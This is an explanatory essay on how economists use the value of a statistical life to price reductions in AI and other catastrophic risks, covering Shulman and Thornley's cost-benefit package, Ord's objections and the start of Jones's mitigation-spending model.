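# Pricing AI extinction risk by adding up the value of a statistical life

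## What is the value of a statistical life, and what does it mean to add it up?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Governments use it to judge whether a safety measure, such as a crash barrier or a tighter limit on soot, is worth its cost. Carl Shulman, Elliott Thornley, the economist Charles Jones and others have applied the same figure to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence kills much or all of humanity. They add up what everyone in a population would pay to slightly lower their own chance of dying. They treat the total as a price for lowering a risk that everyone shares, which can be compared with the cost of the measures that would lower it.

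Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a contaminated well that gives each resident a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. On average, one resident would die. If each would pay up to $1,000 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). In general, if a person would pay an amount w for a small reduction r in the probability of dying, that person's VSL is w/r. For each resident here, that is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a similar example, in which 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000.

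The VSL is a rate, like a speed. A car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour for one minute without covering 100 kilometres. Similarly, a resident of the town who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying may not own $10 million, and there may be no sum she would accept in exchange for dying. As EPA stresses, the VSL does not estimate what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The name misleads people. EPA once proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, because the usual term calls to mind a mugger demanding "your money or your life", and British and Canadian officials prefer "value of a prevented fatality".

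Agencies did not always use the VSL. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, the economist Viscusi (2015) recalls a 1982 dispute over a rule on labelling workplace hazards. The US workplace safety agency thought lives too sacred to value, so it counted only the "cost of death", meaning lost earnings and medical bills. By that measure the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. The government brought in Viscusi to settle the dispute. He used a VSL of $3 million, roughly ten times the cost of death, and the benefits then exceeded the costs. The Reagan administration approved the rule, and other agencies began using the VSL too. Viscusi would like to credit the economic reasoning, but concedes that the agencies probably also liked a tenfold increase in the estimated benefits of their own rules.

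### How economists estimate it

Most American estimates come from wages. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that workers want extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous jobs. Sometimes this premium is explicit, as when the Philadelphia Zoo paid elephant handlers $1,000 a year more than other keepers. Usually economists must estimate it from pay data, by comparing workers in riskier and safer jobs while holding the other features of the work constant. In 2015 Viscusi put the average American estimate at about $9 million. At that rate, a worker who faces the average risk of dying on the job, about 1 in 25,000 a year, earns $360 extra for it. The inference holds only if workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken others.

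Purchases offer a second kind of evidence. People pay more for safer used cars, buy smoke detectors, and bid up the price of houses far from environmental hazards. Economists call evidence from both wages and purchases revealed preference, because they infer the value from what people do. In stated preference studies, they instead use surveys to ask people what a small reduction in risk would be worth to them. The United States has relied on wages and Europe on surveys, partly because, as Viscusi notes, British wage data give unstable results.

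Researchers disagree about how far to trust the surveys. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, recommends that US agencies not use them for most deaths, because he thinks researchers and journals select so heavily among survey results that the published ones are unreliable. Wage studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. Those that rely on older counts of workplace deaths may overstate the VSL by 70 to 80 percent, while those that use the government's full census of fatal injuries at work are less affected. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), pools more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies of both kinds in 49 countries and is the largest such review so far.

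Estimates of the VSL vary widely whichever method produces them. OECD's averages range from about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries to between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in OECD and high-income ones, and income explains much of the gap. Within the United States, Viscusi reports values far below $9 million for workers in dangerous jobs and $20 million or more for workers in safe ones, which makes sense if people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs. An average VSL therefore doesn't describe any particular person, but it is good enough for a rule that affects a broad cross-section of the public, and a risk of human extinction affects everyone.

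### What governments use now

US departments each choose one central figure and update it. In March 2026 the health department adopted $14.1 million for risks in that year, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The transport department uses almost the same number, $14.2 million, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures it has since updated to a 2025 base year. Elsewhere the values are lower and often older. The OECD found that Canada's treasury board still required, as of 2024, a value based on literature from before 2004, while New Zealand's transport agency more than doubled its value from one year to the next. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) offers an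 interim global average for use until the World Health Organization settles its method.

| Body or study | VSL | Money of |
|---|---|---|
| US health department | $14.1 million | 2025 |
| US transport department | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| EPA, default guidance | $7.4 million, updated to the year of analysis | 2006 |
| Treasury Board of Canada | 8 million Canadian dollars | 2020 |
| New Zealand Transport Agency | 12.5 million New Zealand dollars | 2023 |
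| Pega and colleagues, world average | 3.76 million international dollars | 2024 |

(An international dollar buys in any country what a US dollar buys in the United States.)

The textbook example's $10 million is somewhat low for the United States today, and the gap will widen over the next few years. The health department starts from a review that gave $9 million at 2013 prices and incomes, then raises that figure for inflation and growth in real earnings. Kearsley assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, so the central value reaches $15.6 million by 2035 even without inflation.

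In January 2026 EPA, a large user of the VSL, stopped putting a money value on the lives that its rules on fine particles and ozone would save, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. According to the paraphrase in Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency explained that such figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted, and that it would keep quantifying the cuts in emissions while it looked for other techniques. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* answers EPA point by point, defending the VSL and arguing that the agency has abandoned its own guidelines. The health and transport departments both updated their VSL figures two months after EPA's decision, so the VSL remains standard in American safety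 policy outside EPA's rules on those two pollutants.

### Willingness to pay, willingness to accept and the Kaldor–Hicks test

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit. The residents with the bad well each had a WTP of $1,000 for a lower risk of death. Suppose instead that the water is clean and a factory wants to introduce the 1-in-10,000 risk. A resident's willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take as compensation for bearing that risk.

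For a small risk, WTP and WTA should be nearly equal, since $1,000 more or less hardly changes how much a person of ordinary means values either money or safety. Wage studies depend on this because they measure the extra pay for which workers accept danger, and agencies then use the result as what people would pay to avoid danger. Viscusi cites reassuring evidence that VSL showed no statistically significant difference between workers who moved to riskier jobs and those who moved to safer ones. But he also reports that WTA is often quite different from WTP in practice, with a premium too large for any account of rational choice to explain, and he recommends that agencies use WTP unless they can show that a WTA figure is valid.

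The usual reason given for a government to add up these amounts is the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay compensation.

If a filter for the town's well costs $8 million, the council could fund it by taxing half the residents $1,600 each. The added safety is worth $1,000 to each resident, so the 5,000 taxpayers would end up $600 worse off and the other 5,000 residents $1,000 better off. The filter still passes because the winners could compensate the losers. If each untaxed resident gave $700 to a taxed one, the untaxed resident would still be $300 better off, and the taxed one would be $100 better off.

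There was no need to trace who paid what. Write w for what each person would pay for the measure and c for what it costs that person. Each person's net gain is w − c, and the total of the net gains is total WTP minus total cost: here $10 million minus $8 million. When that total is positive, the gains of the gainers exceed the losses of the losers, so there is enough money to make up every loss with some left over. When it is negative, no set of transfers can do it. To add WTP across people and subtract the cost is therefore to apply the Kaldor–Hicks test, provided that each person's WTP and share of the cost measure that person's gain and loss accurately. (Strictly, where a measure adds to somebody's risk, that person's loss is what they would accept for it, which is one reason the gap between WTA and WTP matters.)

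EPA describes the test in these terms without naming it, and adds that it ignores how benefits and costs are distributed. The test does not require the untaxed half of the town to pay anybody. It also compares dollars rather than welfare, so it differs from Harsanyi's weighted sum of people's expected utilities. The standard defence is that economists know how to measure WTP but have no special authority to decide who ought to be rich. Viscusi says roughly this when he describes traditional analysis as working from the current distribution of income.

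### The sum for a shared catastrophe

The formula for a danger that threatens everyone is short. Let N be the number of people, r the reduction in each person's risk of death, and V the VSL. Each person would pay r × V, so together they would pay

N × r × V.

For a risk of extinction, r is the fall in the probability of the catastrophe, because everyone dies if it happens. For a disaster that would kill a tenth of the population at random, r is a tenth of the fall in the disaster's probability.

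The United States has about 340 million people. If a measure lowers each person's risk of death by one in a million and the VSL is $10 million, each person would pay $10 for it, and the whole country would pay $3.4 billion. Mitigation spending (money spent to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe) that achieves this reduction therefore passes the Kaldor–Hicks test at $3 billion and fails it at $4 billion.

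Expected deaths give the same figure. To calculate them, the analyst multiplies the number of deaths in each outcome by its probability and adds the results. One chance in a million of losing 340 million people is 340 expected deaths, which at $10 million each come to $3.4 billion. The formula gives the same answer for a pollutant that kills about 340 scattered people every year and for a one-in-a-million chance that nobody survives. If the measure lowers the risk in several years, the analyst calculates the value for each year and discounts the later ones, as Pega and colleagues recommend for expected deaths in general.

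Each of the three letters in the formula involves a choice, and for N the choice is who counts. A national government that counts only its own residents will undervalue a measure that protects the whole world, and almost all the people protected by preventing extinction live in other countries. Viscusi, writing about climate policy, wants the primary analysis to use domestic benefits, because American statutes refer to benefits to "the Nation", with global benefits reported alongside where they are relevant. He would count protection of foreigners as a benefit to Americans to the extent that Americans care about them or other countries act in return. Even within a country, *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, a study of the first wave of COVID-19 in the United States, points out that present-day markets do not reflect the preferences of children, the unborn and future generations. An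 agency can simply assign children a VSL, but the formula as it stands has no term for people who do not yet exist and who never will if the catastrophe happens.

The second choice is which V to use. Replacing $10 million with the US health department's central value raises the American sum from $3.4 billion to about $4.8 billion; the department's low and high values give about $2.2 billion and $7.3 billion. For the world's 8.12 billion people, the average that Pega and colleagues propose gives about 30 billion international dollars for the same one-in-a-million reduction, whereas applying the health department's central value to everybody gives about $114 billion. OECD advises using a national value for each country that a policy affects, but allows that a common value may sometimes be right, so that similar deaths receive similar consideration. Agencies have also had to decide whether V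 should vary with age. EPA once tried a VSL 37 percent lower for people over 65 and dropped it after a public outcry. The US consumer safety commission doubled the value for children in some of its analyses, then withdrew that guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) and returned to one figure for all ages. When an agency gives everyone the same V, the total may not equal what the people concerned would actually pay, so it is less closely tied to the Kaldor–Hicks test.

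The remaining question is whose probability r is. In the town example, a laboratory can test the water, and in wage studies the risk comes from counting workers who died. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and people's beliefs about the risk differ enormously. Someone who thinks the danger is science fiction would not pay even ten cents to reduce it, while someone who expects a catastrophe within the decade might pay much more than $10. The formula multiplies the VSL by the analyst's estimate of r instead of theirs, so it gives the amount people would pay if they believed the analyst.

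For ordinary hazards, Viscusi tells agencies to use the mean estimate of a risk rather than the upper bound, which is sound advice when there is enough evidence to establish a mean. For AI extinction, it mostly shifts the disagreement to what the mean should be, because the experts whose estimates one might average are themselves far apart. The sum is proportional to r, the reduction in each person's risk, and estimates of r can differ far more than estimates of the VSL. The health department's high VSL is only a little over three times its low one. At a VSL of $10 million, a programme that lowers each American's risk by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion, and one that lowers it by one in a thousand is worth $3.4 trillion. Two analysts who agree on the VSL could assign those two values to the same programme.

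## How do Shulman and Thornley work out what preventing a catastrophe is worth?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of sum to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the United States should pay for the package even if it counts only the benefits to its citizens alive today. Earlier writers had put a price on human extinction, mostly from particle colliders and asteroids, and they disagreed about what a life is worth when the chance of losing it is tiny.

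### Earlier prices for extinction

Before a particle collider started up at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could turn the Earth into a small ball of very dense matter. A panel for the European laboratory CERN argued from astronomical evidence that the probability of such a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life, and called this a safe limit. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the limit by the world's six billion people to get 120 expected deaths, a calculation that the leader of the CERN panel called "absurd". A second team's most cautious limit gave 60,000. These were upper limits, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero, but he doubted that any government would have authorised a physics experiment certain to kill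 120 people.

Kent put no money value on the deaths, but the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner did in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion, and doubled the result as a rough allowance for future generations, which gave $600 trillion. Posner knew that VSL estimates from wage studies were several million dollars, but he cut the value about a hundredfold for any risk below one in a million, partly because people's difficulty with minuscule probabilities "would cause them to ignore the risk completely", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson.

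The asteroid figures in Parson's *The Big One* (2007) show that the cut has odd results. A strike that kills everyone has a probability below one in a million a year, so Posner puts its cost at $600 trillion. A smaller strike that kills 1.5 billion people is more likely, so he uses $2 million per life, and the total is $3 quadrillion. The smaller strike is therefore counted as five times as bad as extinction, even though three quarters of humanity would survive it.

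Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. Posner noted that the published studies don't cover such small risks, but they hardly could, since at $5 million a life the sums involved would be a few dollars or less. He cited evidence that people ignore tiny risks, but they also exaggerate tiny risks that are unfamiliar or dreaded. Posner also argued that the rate might change for very small risks because it changes for large ones. Parson answers that standard models of consistent choice predict a changing rate for large risks but a constant one below roughly one in a thousand.

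In *The Black Hole Case*, a law article about the Large Hadron Collider, Johnson (2009) rejected the cut more bluntly, writing, "Dead is dead." He argued that a life does not lose value because its loss is improbable, and that it is irrational to demand disproportionately little money for bearing a tiny risk. His argument goes too far for large risks, but he and Parson reach the same answer for tiny ones. Johnson multiplied an unadjusted $5 million per life by six billion people and got $30 quadrillion, fifty times Posner's total.

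Posner had found that the Brookhaven collider made a net loss of $100 million once he counted the risk of extinction. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others he thought were no worse, raising the yearly benefit of the research from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. These changes turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson did not want anyone to rely on his result, and he concluded that cost-benefit analysis is little help in understanding such cases.

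Jason Matheny assessed asteroid defence both with and without counting future generations. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he counted the value of all future human lives, and on his figures asteroid defence would cost only about $2.50 per year of life saved, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his other calculation, that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. Actual spending was then about $4 million a year, by Posner's count. Like Matheny's second calculation, Shulman and Thornley's leaves out future generations. They warn against counting all future lives and then applying a government's usual limit on cost per life, because that would justify more spending than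 most citizens would accept.

Climate economists needed a similar price. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) uses a model in which very bad outcomes are improbable, but their probability falls so slowly as they get worse that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to specify how much consumption people would give up to lower the risk that civilisation dies out. He called this a "VSL-like parameter". His conclusions about climate policy depend heavily on it, but nobody can estimate it from wages, and he could say only that it is presumably very big.

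### The calculation, line by line

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the probability, they rely mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk to humanity's future over the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and elsewhere he gives about 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves about a 17 percent chance of at least one.

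They then assume the risk is the same in every decade. If x is the risk per decade, (1 − x)¹⁰ must equal 0.83, so x is about 1.85 percent. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, and the world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. Each person's chance of dying if one happens is therefore at least 5/9. This puts an American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe over the decade at 5/9 × 1.85 percent or more, which is about 1.03 percent. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1 percent. That is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same decade.

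Next they add up the cost of the package. Most of the money is for pandemics. They include $176.4 billion for vaccines, protective equipment and other preparations, which is the Biden administration's five-year request doubled to cover ten years. Another $122.4 billion is for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would check rivers and wastewater for new pathogens, and $0.8 billion would strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war and up to $10 billion for research on making AI systems do what people intend, on how those systems work internally, and on AI governance. The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

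They assume that this package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

- 0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points off each American's risk of death
- 0.055 percent × 330 million people = 181,500 expected American lives
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

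The $7 million is the bottom of the US transport department's 2021 range for the VSL. In the last step, Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit at 7 percent a year, the higher of the two rates that the White House regulatory office told agencies to use. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade. Even so, the package is worth $646 billion and costs at most $400 billion.

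Some of the people the package would save in 2035 are not born yet. To exclude them, Shulman and Thornley use population projections and life expectancies to estimate who would live the extra years. About 80 percent of those years would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Counting only their share reduces the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs too cautious. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect, and they would rather use the transport department's central VSL and a 3 percent discount rate.

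| Input or result | Cautious case | Preferred case |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Share of Americans who die in one | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| VSL | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7 percent | 3 percent |
| Value to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $1.60 | $20 |

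The preferred case is worth about twelve times as much as the cautious one. The larger effect multiplies the value by five, and the higher VSL and lower discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half.

Both cases leave out some benefits of the package, which would also protect foreigners and prevent smaller disasters. Shulman and Thornley also suggest that people would pay more to avoid dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered plague than in a car crash. The EPA and the British Treasury have similarly recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer.

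Some health economists would object that agencies that buy medical treatment pay far less for a year of life than the VSL implies. Preventing a catastrophe that killed every American would save about 14.6 billion years of life. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it is worth half that, and the package as a whole fails a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley answer that the $50,000 figure is arbitrary and that nobody has updated it for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s. They also believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

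### Which numbers are evidence

The VSL and the discount rate come from official guidance, the population from ordinary statistics, and the pandemic costs from a budget request and published plans. The $10 billion for AI is a round allowance, not an estimate made by adding up the costs of particular programmes.

The risk estimates are informed opinion. Ord's 10 percent for AI is the product of a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10 percent by 2070, and the median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put it at 5 percent. These forecasts are several years old, and if advanced AI arrives sooner than they assumed, spreading the risk evenly over the century understates this decade's share.

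Ord defines an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential. AI systems that took power and left people alive would cause one, yet Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10 percent as the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion, although Shulman himself thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than the studies behind that assumption suggest.

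The $646 billion depends directly on how much the package reduces the risk, which Shulman and Thornley estimate separately. Their calculation of an American's 1 percent risk shows only that there is a danger worth reducing. To defend their estimate of a 0.1-point reduction, they imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we are unsure of. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. This explains what the 0.1 points means but gives no independent reason to believe the number, and they concede that a full defence would need more detail than they have room for.

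The risk estimates do help us judge whether the claim is plausible. If the risk is 1.85 percent, about 18 in every thousand possible worlds suffer a catastrophe, and the package has to save one of them. That seems a modest requirement for $400 billion. If the risk is ten times lower, as a sceptic might think, the package has to prevent more than half of all catastrophes.

If the package reduces the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the assumed effect, it saves an expected 18,150 American lives. In the cautious case, those lives are worth $65 billion, or 16 cents for every dollar spent. Shulman and Thornley's preferred VSL and discount rate raise the value to $161 billion, which is still less than the package costs. But their preferred estimate of the effect is 0.5 points, and with the same VSL and discount rate, even a tenth of that is worth $805 billion, twice the cost. In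 the cautious case, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, or 1 in 1,600. No data could show an analyst whether the true reduction is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Shulman and Thornley's second argument about pandemics does not rely on a guess about unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics of that severity have occurred about once a century. Reducing the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the $30 billion that the pandemic measures would cost. The size of the reduction is again a judgement, but the 1 percent starting risk is based on how often such pandemics have occurred.

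AI has no such record, so the case for spending on it rests on the speculative part of the calculation. But AI takes at most $10 billion, about 3 percent of the itemised cost. On the cautious figures, that money pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. If AI work accounted for only a tenth of the package's assumed effect, it would be worth $65 billion. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the 5/9 becomes 1 and the value nearly doubles. A small AI budget therefore passes a cost-benefit test on quite weak assumptions. Shulman and Thornley do not say what a budget ten or a hundred times larger would achieve, and they test only one package, whereas Jones's model looks for the best amount to spend.

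### Ord's objections to the sum

Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, commented on a draft. He was sympathetic to the idea that concern for living people justifies substantial spending, but he did not think the numbers quite supported it.

He pointed out that cost-benefit analysis should examine each part of a package, and each additional sum of money, separately. If the package as a whole barely passes and its parts differ in value, some parts must fail, and the government should fund only the others. The Observatory, for instance, costs $122 billion, and on the cautious figures it would have to lower the risk by about 0.019 percentage points on its own to pass. Parson had made a similar complaint about Posner, who compared total spending with total expected loss instead of asking what the next dollar would achieve.

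Thornley agreed that this mattered, but said that the published calculation had been deliberately pessimistic at every step and that each measure would plausibly pass on more reasonable figures. He added a paragraph to make this clear, and the final version gives the ratio of more than 20. Ord replied that in that case future versions should begin with the more realistic figures. After the exchange, the argument relied mainly on a guess of 0.5 points rather than the smaller guess of 0.1.

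Ord also doubted that the argument would work outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and he estimated that its official value for preventing a death is about a fifth of the American figure. The package would therefore be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to the British government alone. Even the preferred benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8, so the package would cost more than it was worth. Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. On the cautious figures, for example, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States but worthwhile for a coalition. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when everyone would gain. Thornley offered the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a hopeful precedent, because it was in America's interest to act alone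 and even more so if others joined.

Finally, Ord noted that officials usually disapprove of basing large spending decisions on speculative estimates. Thornley accepted that this was a major problem, but suggested that a speculative estimate, if unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high. But nobody has a track record of preventing global catastrophes that could be used to check such estimates for bias.

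### Why they ask governments for no more than this

Shulman and Thornley address their argument partly to longtermists, people especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many longtermists want to prevent extinction mainly because it would rule out an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a government that based its policy on this concern would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from mildly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would not keep such a government in office, which is what Shulman and Thornley mean by calling the policy "democratically unacceptable".

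Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis to be acceptable because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety and because American agencies already use it. The policies it supports tend not to cost people much more than the benefit is worth to them. This is true on average but not for every person. The filter for the town's well, for example, passed the Kaldor–Hicks test even though it left half the residents worse off.

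Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis. The measures that save the most living people per dollar, such as AI safety research and biosecurity, are often the ones that do most to prevent extinction, and a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would fund them first. Further spending would achieve less, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak ends in an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research that halves the first probability cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point, and so does an early-warning network that halves the second. If a government already has one of them, adding the other cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point.

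How far this reassures longtermists about AI depends on what would reduce the risk. If cheap research removes most of the danger, a more expensive policy can add little. But the two policies could differ a lot if the danger falls substantially only when governments slow the technology down at great cost. Shulman and Thornley illustrate their claim with a graph of measures, but they call the measures' positions provisional and do not estimate the remaining gap between the two policies.

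Shulman and Thornley accept that the VSL cannot justify the cost of refuges, sealed shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because a refuge saves too few living people. To fund refuges, they propose also counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments rather than to protect themselves. The idea comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner (Richard Posner's son) and Cass Sunstein. There are precedents in American regulation. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay so that others could get in, and noted that a few cents each would be enough to justify the rule.

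Economists have a reason to be wary of adding in what people would pay to benefit others. People who care about the benefits to others also care about the costs those others bear, and the two cancel out when an analysis counts both. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not pay for refuges built now, so there is no cost to them to subtract. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Counting this money gives future people some weight in an analysis that otherwise leaves them out, but only as much as living people choose to give them. Longtermists can try to persuade the public to give more, and Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by surveys in which people judged extinction worse after thinking about the long term.

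Shulman and Thornley go further and say that longtermists should commit, in private as well as in public, not to press governments for anything beyond this. Otherwise, citizens may shut longtermists out altogether, suspecting that they would use power to burden the present generation for the sake of future ones.

Ord objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He argued that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and admire leaders who saw a moral truth before the public did, as with the abolition of slavery. He agreed that very expensive policies would not survive an election, but thought "infeasible" was a better word for that. He gave the example of a safety programme that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a statistical life, which he said would be wasteful but which nobody would call undemocratic. Thornley conceded the example and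 narrowed the claim to policies whose cost exceeds what citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large total amount. He maintained that something is wrong with those policies beyond their poor electoral prospects.

Ord also thought Shulman and Thornley had argued against a view that was too easy to reject. He suggested that hardly anyone wants to maximise the number of future lives and ignore politics. A person can believe that extinction would be especially terrible, because it would break a chain of ten thousand generations or because future people matter equally, and still believe in limits on what a government may demand of its citizens. Ord doubted that talk of cost-benefit ratios would move voters or politicians, many of whom find it boring or repellent. Thornley answered that the test sets a limit on what governments should fund, and that campaigners may use whatever arguments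 they like to get funding up to that limit.

Thornley replied that a government can't use the more moderate longtermist views to work out how much a measure must reduce the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. It can with cost-benefit analysis. On the cautious numbers, each $1 billion must reduce the risk by about 0.00015 percentage points. In *The Precipice*, Ord instead suggested a budget, eventually perhaps 1 percent of the world's yearly output, which Thornley thought was a good target. The package that he and Shulman propose would cost the United States about 0.2 percent of its national income a year for ten years.

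## How much of national income does Jones's model say to spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that the best amount to spend on mitigation in his baseline case is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, even if nobody values future generations. That figure depends on mismatched units. With the units matched, the same assumptions make the best amount zero, although it is large again if the risk is as high as many AI researchers say.

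### Two benchmarks

Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans and had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. People cut back on working, travelling and shopping, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones treats the lost output as money the country in effect spent to protect itself. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at 0.3 percent or more, so he suggests similar spending might be worthwhile.

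Jones rightly does not want to rely on this comparison. The pandemic was short, and he says there is little reason to think 4 percent was the best amount to spend. The 0.3 percent also counts only the deaths that happened despite the precautions, so it leaves out the deaths that the spending prevented. An earlier paper by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that, at a mortality rate of 0.44 percent, Americans would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

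The economist Judith Chevalier adds in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones, that people who stayed at home during Covid mostly protected themselves, and that a government could vaccinate its own citizens first. A country that lowers the risk of extinction also protects everyone else, so its Covid spending may be a poor guide to what it would pay to reduce that risk.

Jones's other benchmark is the VSL. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). The total can exceed a year's income because the payment protects perhaps 40 more years of life. If the danger arrives within the next two decades, the person can spread the payment over 20 years, at $5,000 a year. Jones rounds this to 5 percent of GDP.

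But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. In a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the benchmark incomplete because it ignores how well mitigation works. His model is meant to account for this.

### One person, one risk

The model has a representative agent, a single imagined person who stands for the whole country. The agent has an income y, spends x of it on mitigation and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If that does not happen, the danger is over and the agent goes on to a future worth V in utility. A discount factor β makes that future count slightly less than the present. The agent chooses x to maximise

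u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u is the utility of consumption.

Another dollar of mitigation costs the agent the marginal utility of money, u′(c). In return, it lowers the probability of losing the future by a small amount, −δ′(x). The agent should keep spending until the cost of the next dollar equals its benefit:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Jones then rearranges this condition to give spending as a share. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

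x/c = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c) × c).

The left side is mitigation spending relative to consumption. On the right, η is the effectiveness of that spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The next factor is the risk, and the last is the value of the agent's remaining life, measured in multiples of consumption.

For a quick estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01, the risk at 1 percent and the value of life at 180, since $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 the average American consumes in a year. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent, and the answer is almost the same as a share of GDP.

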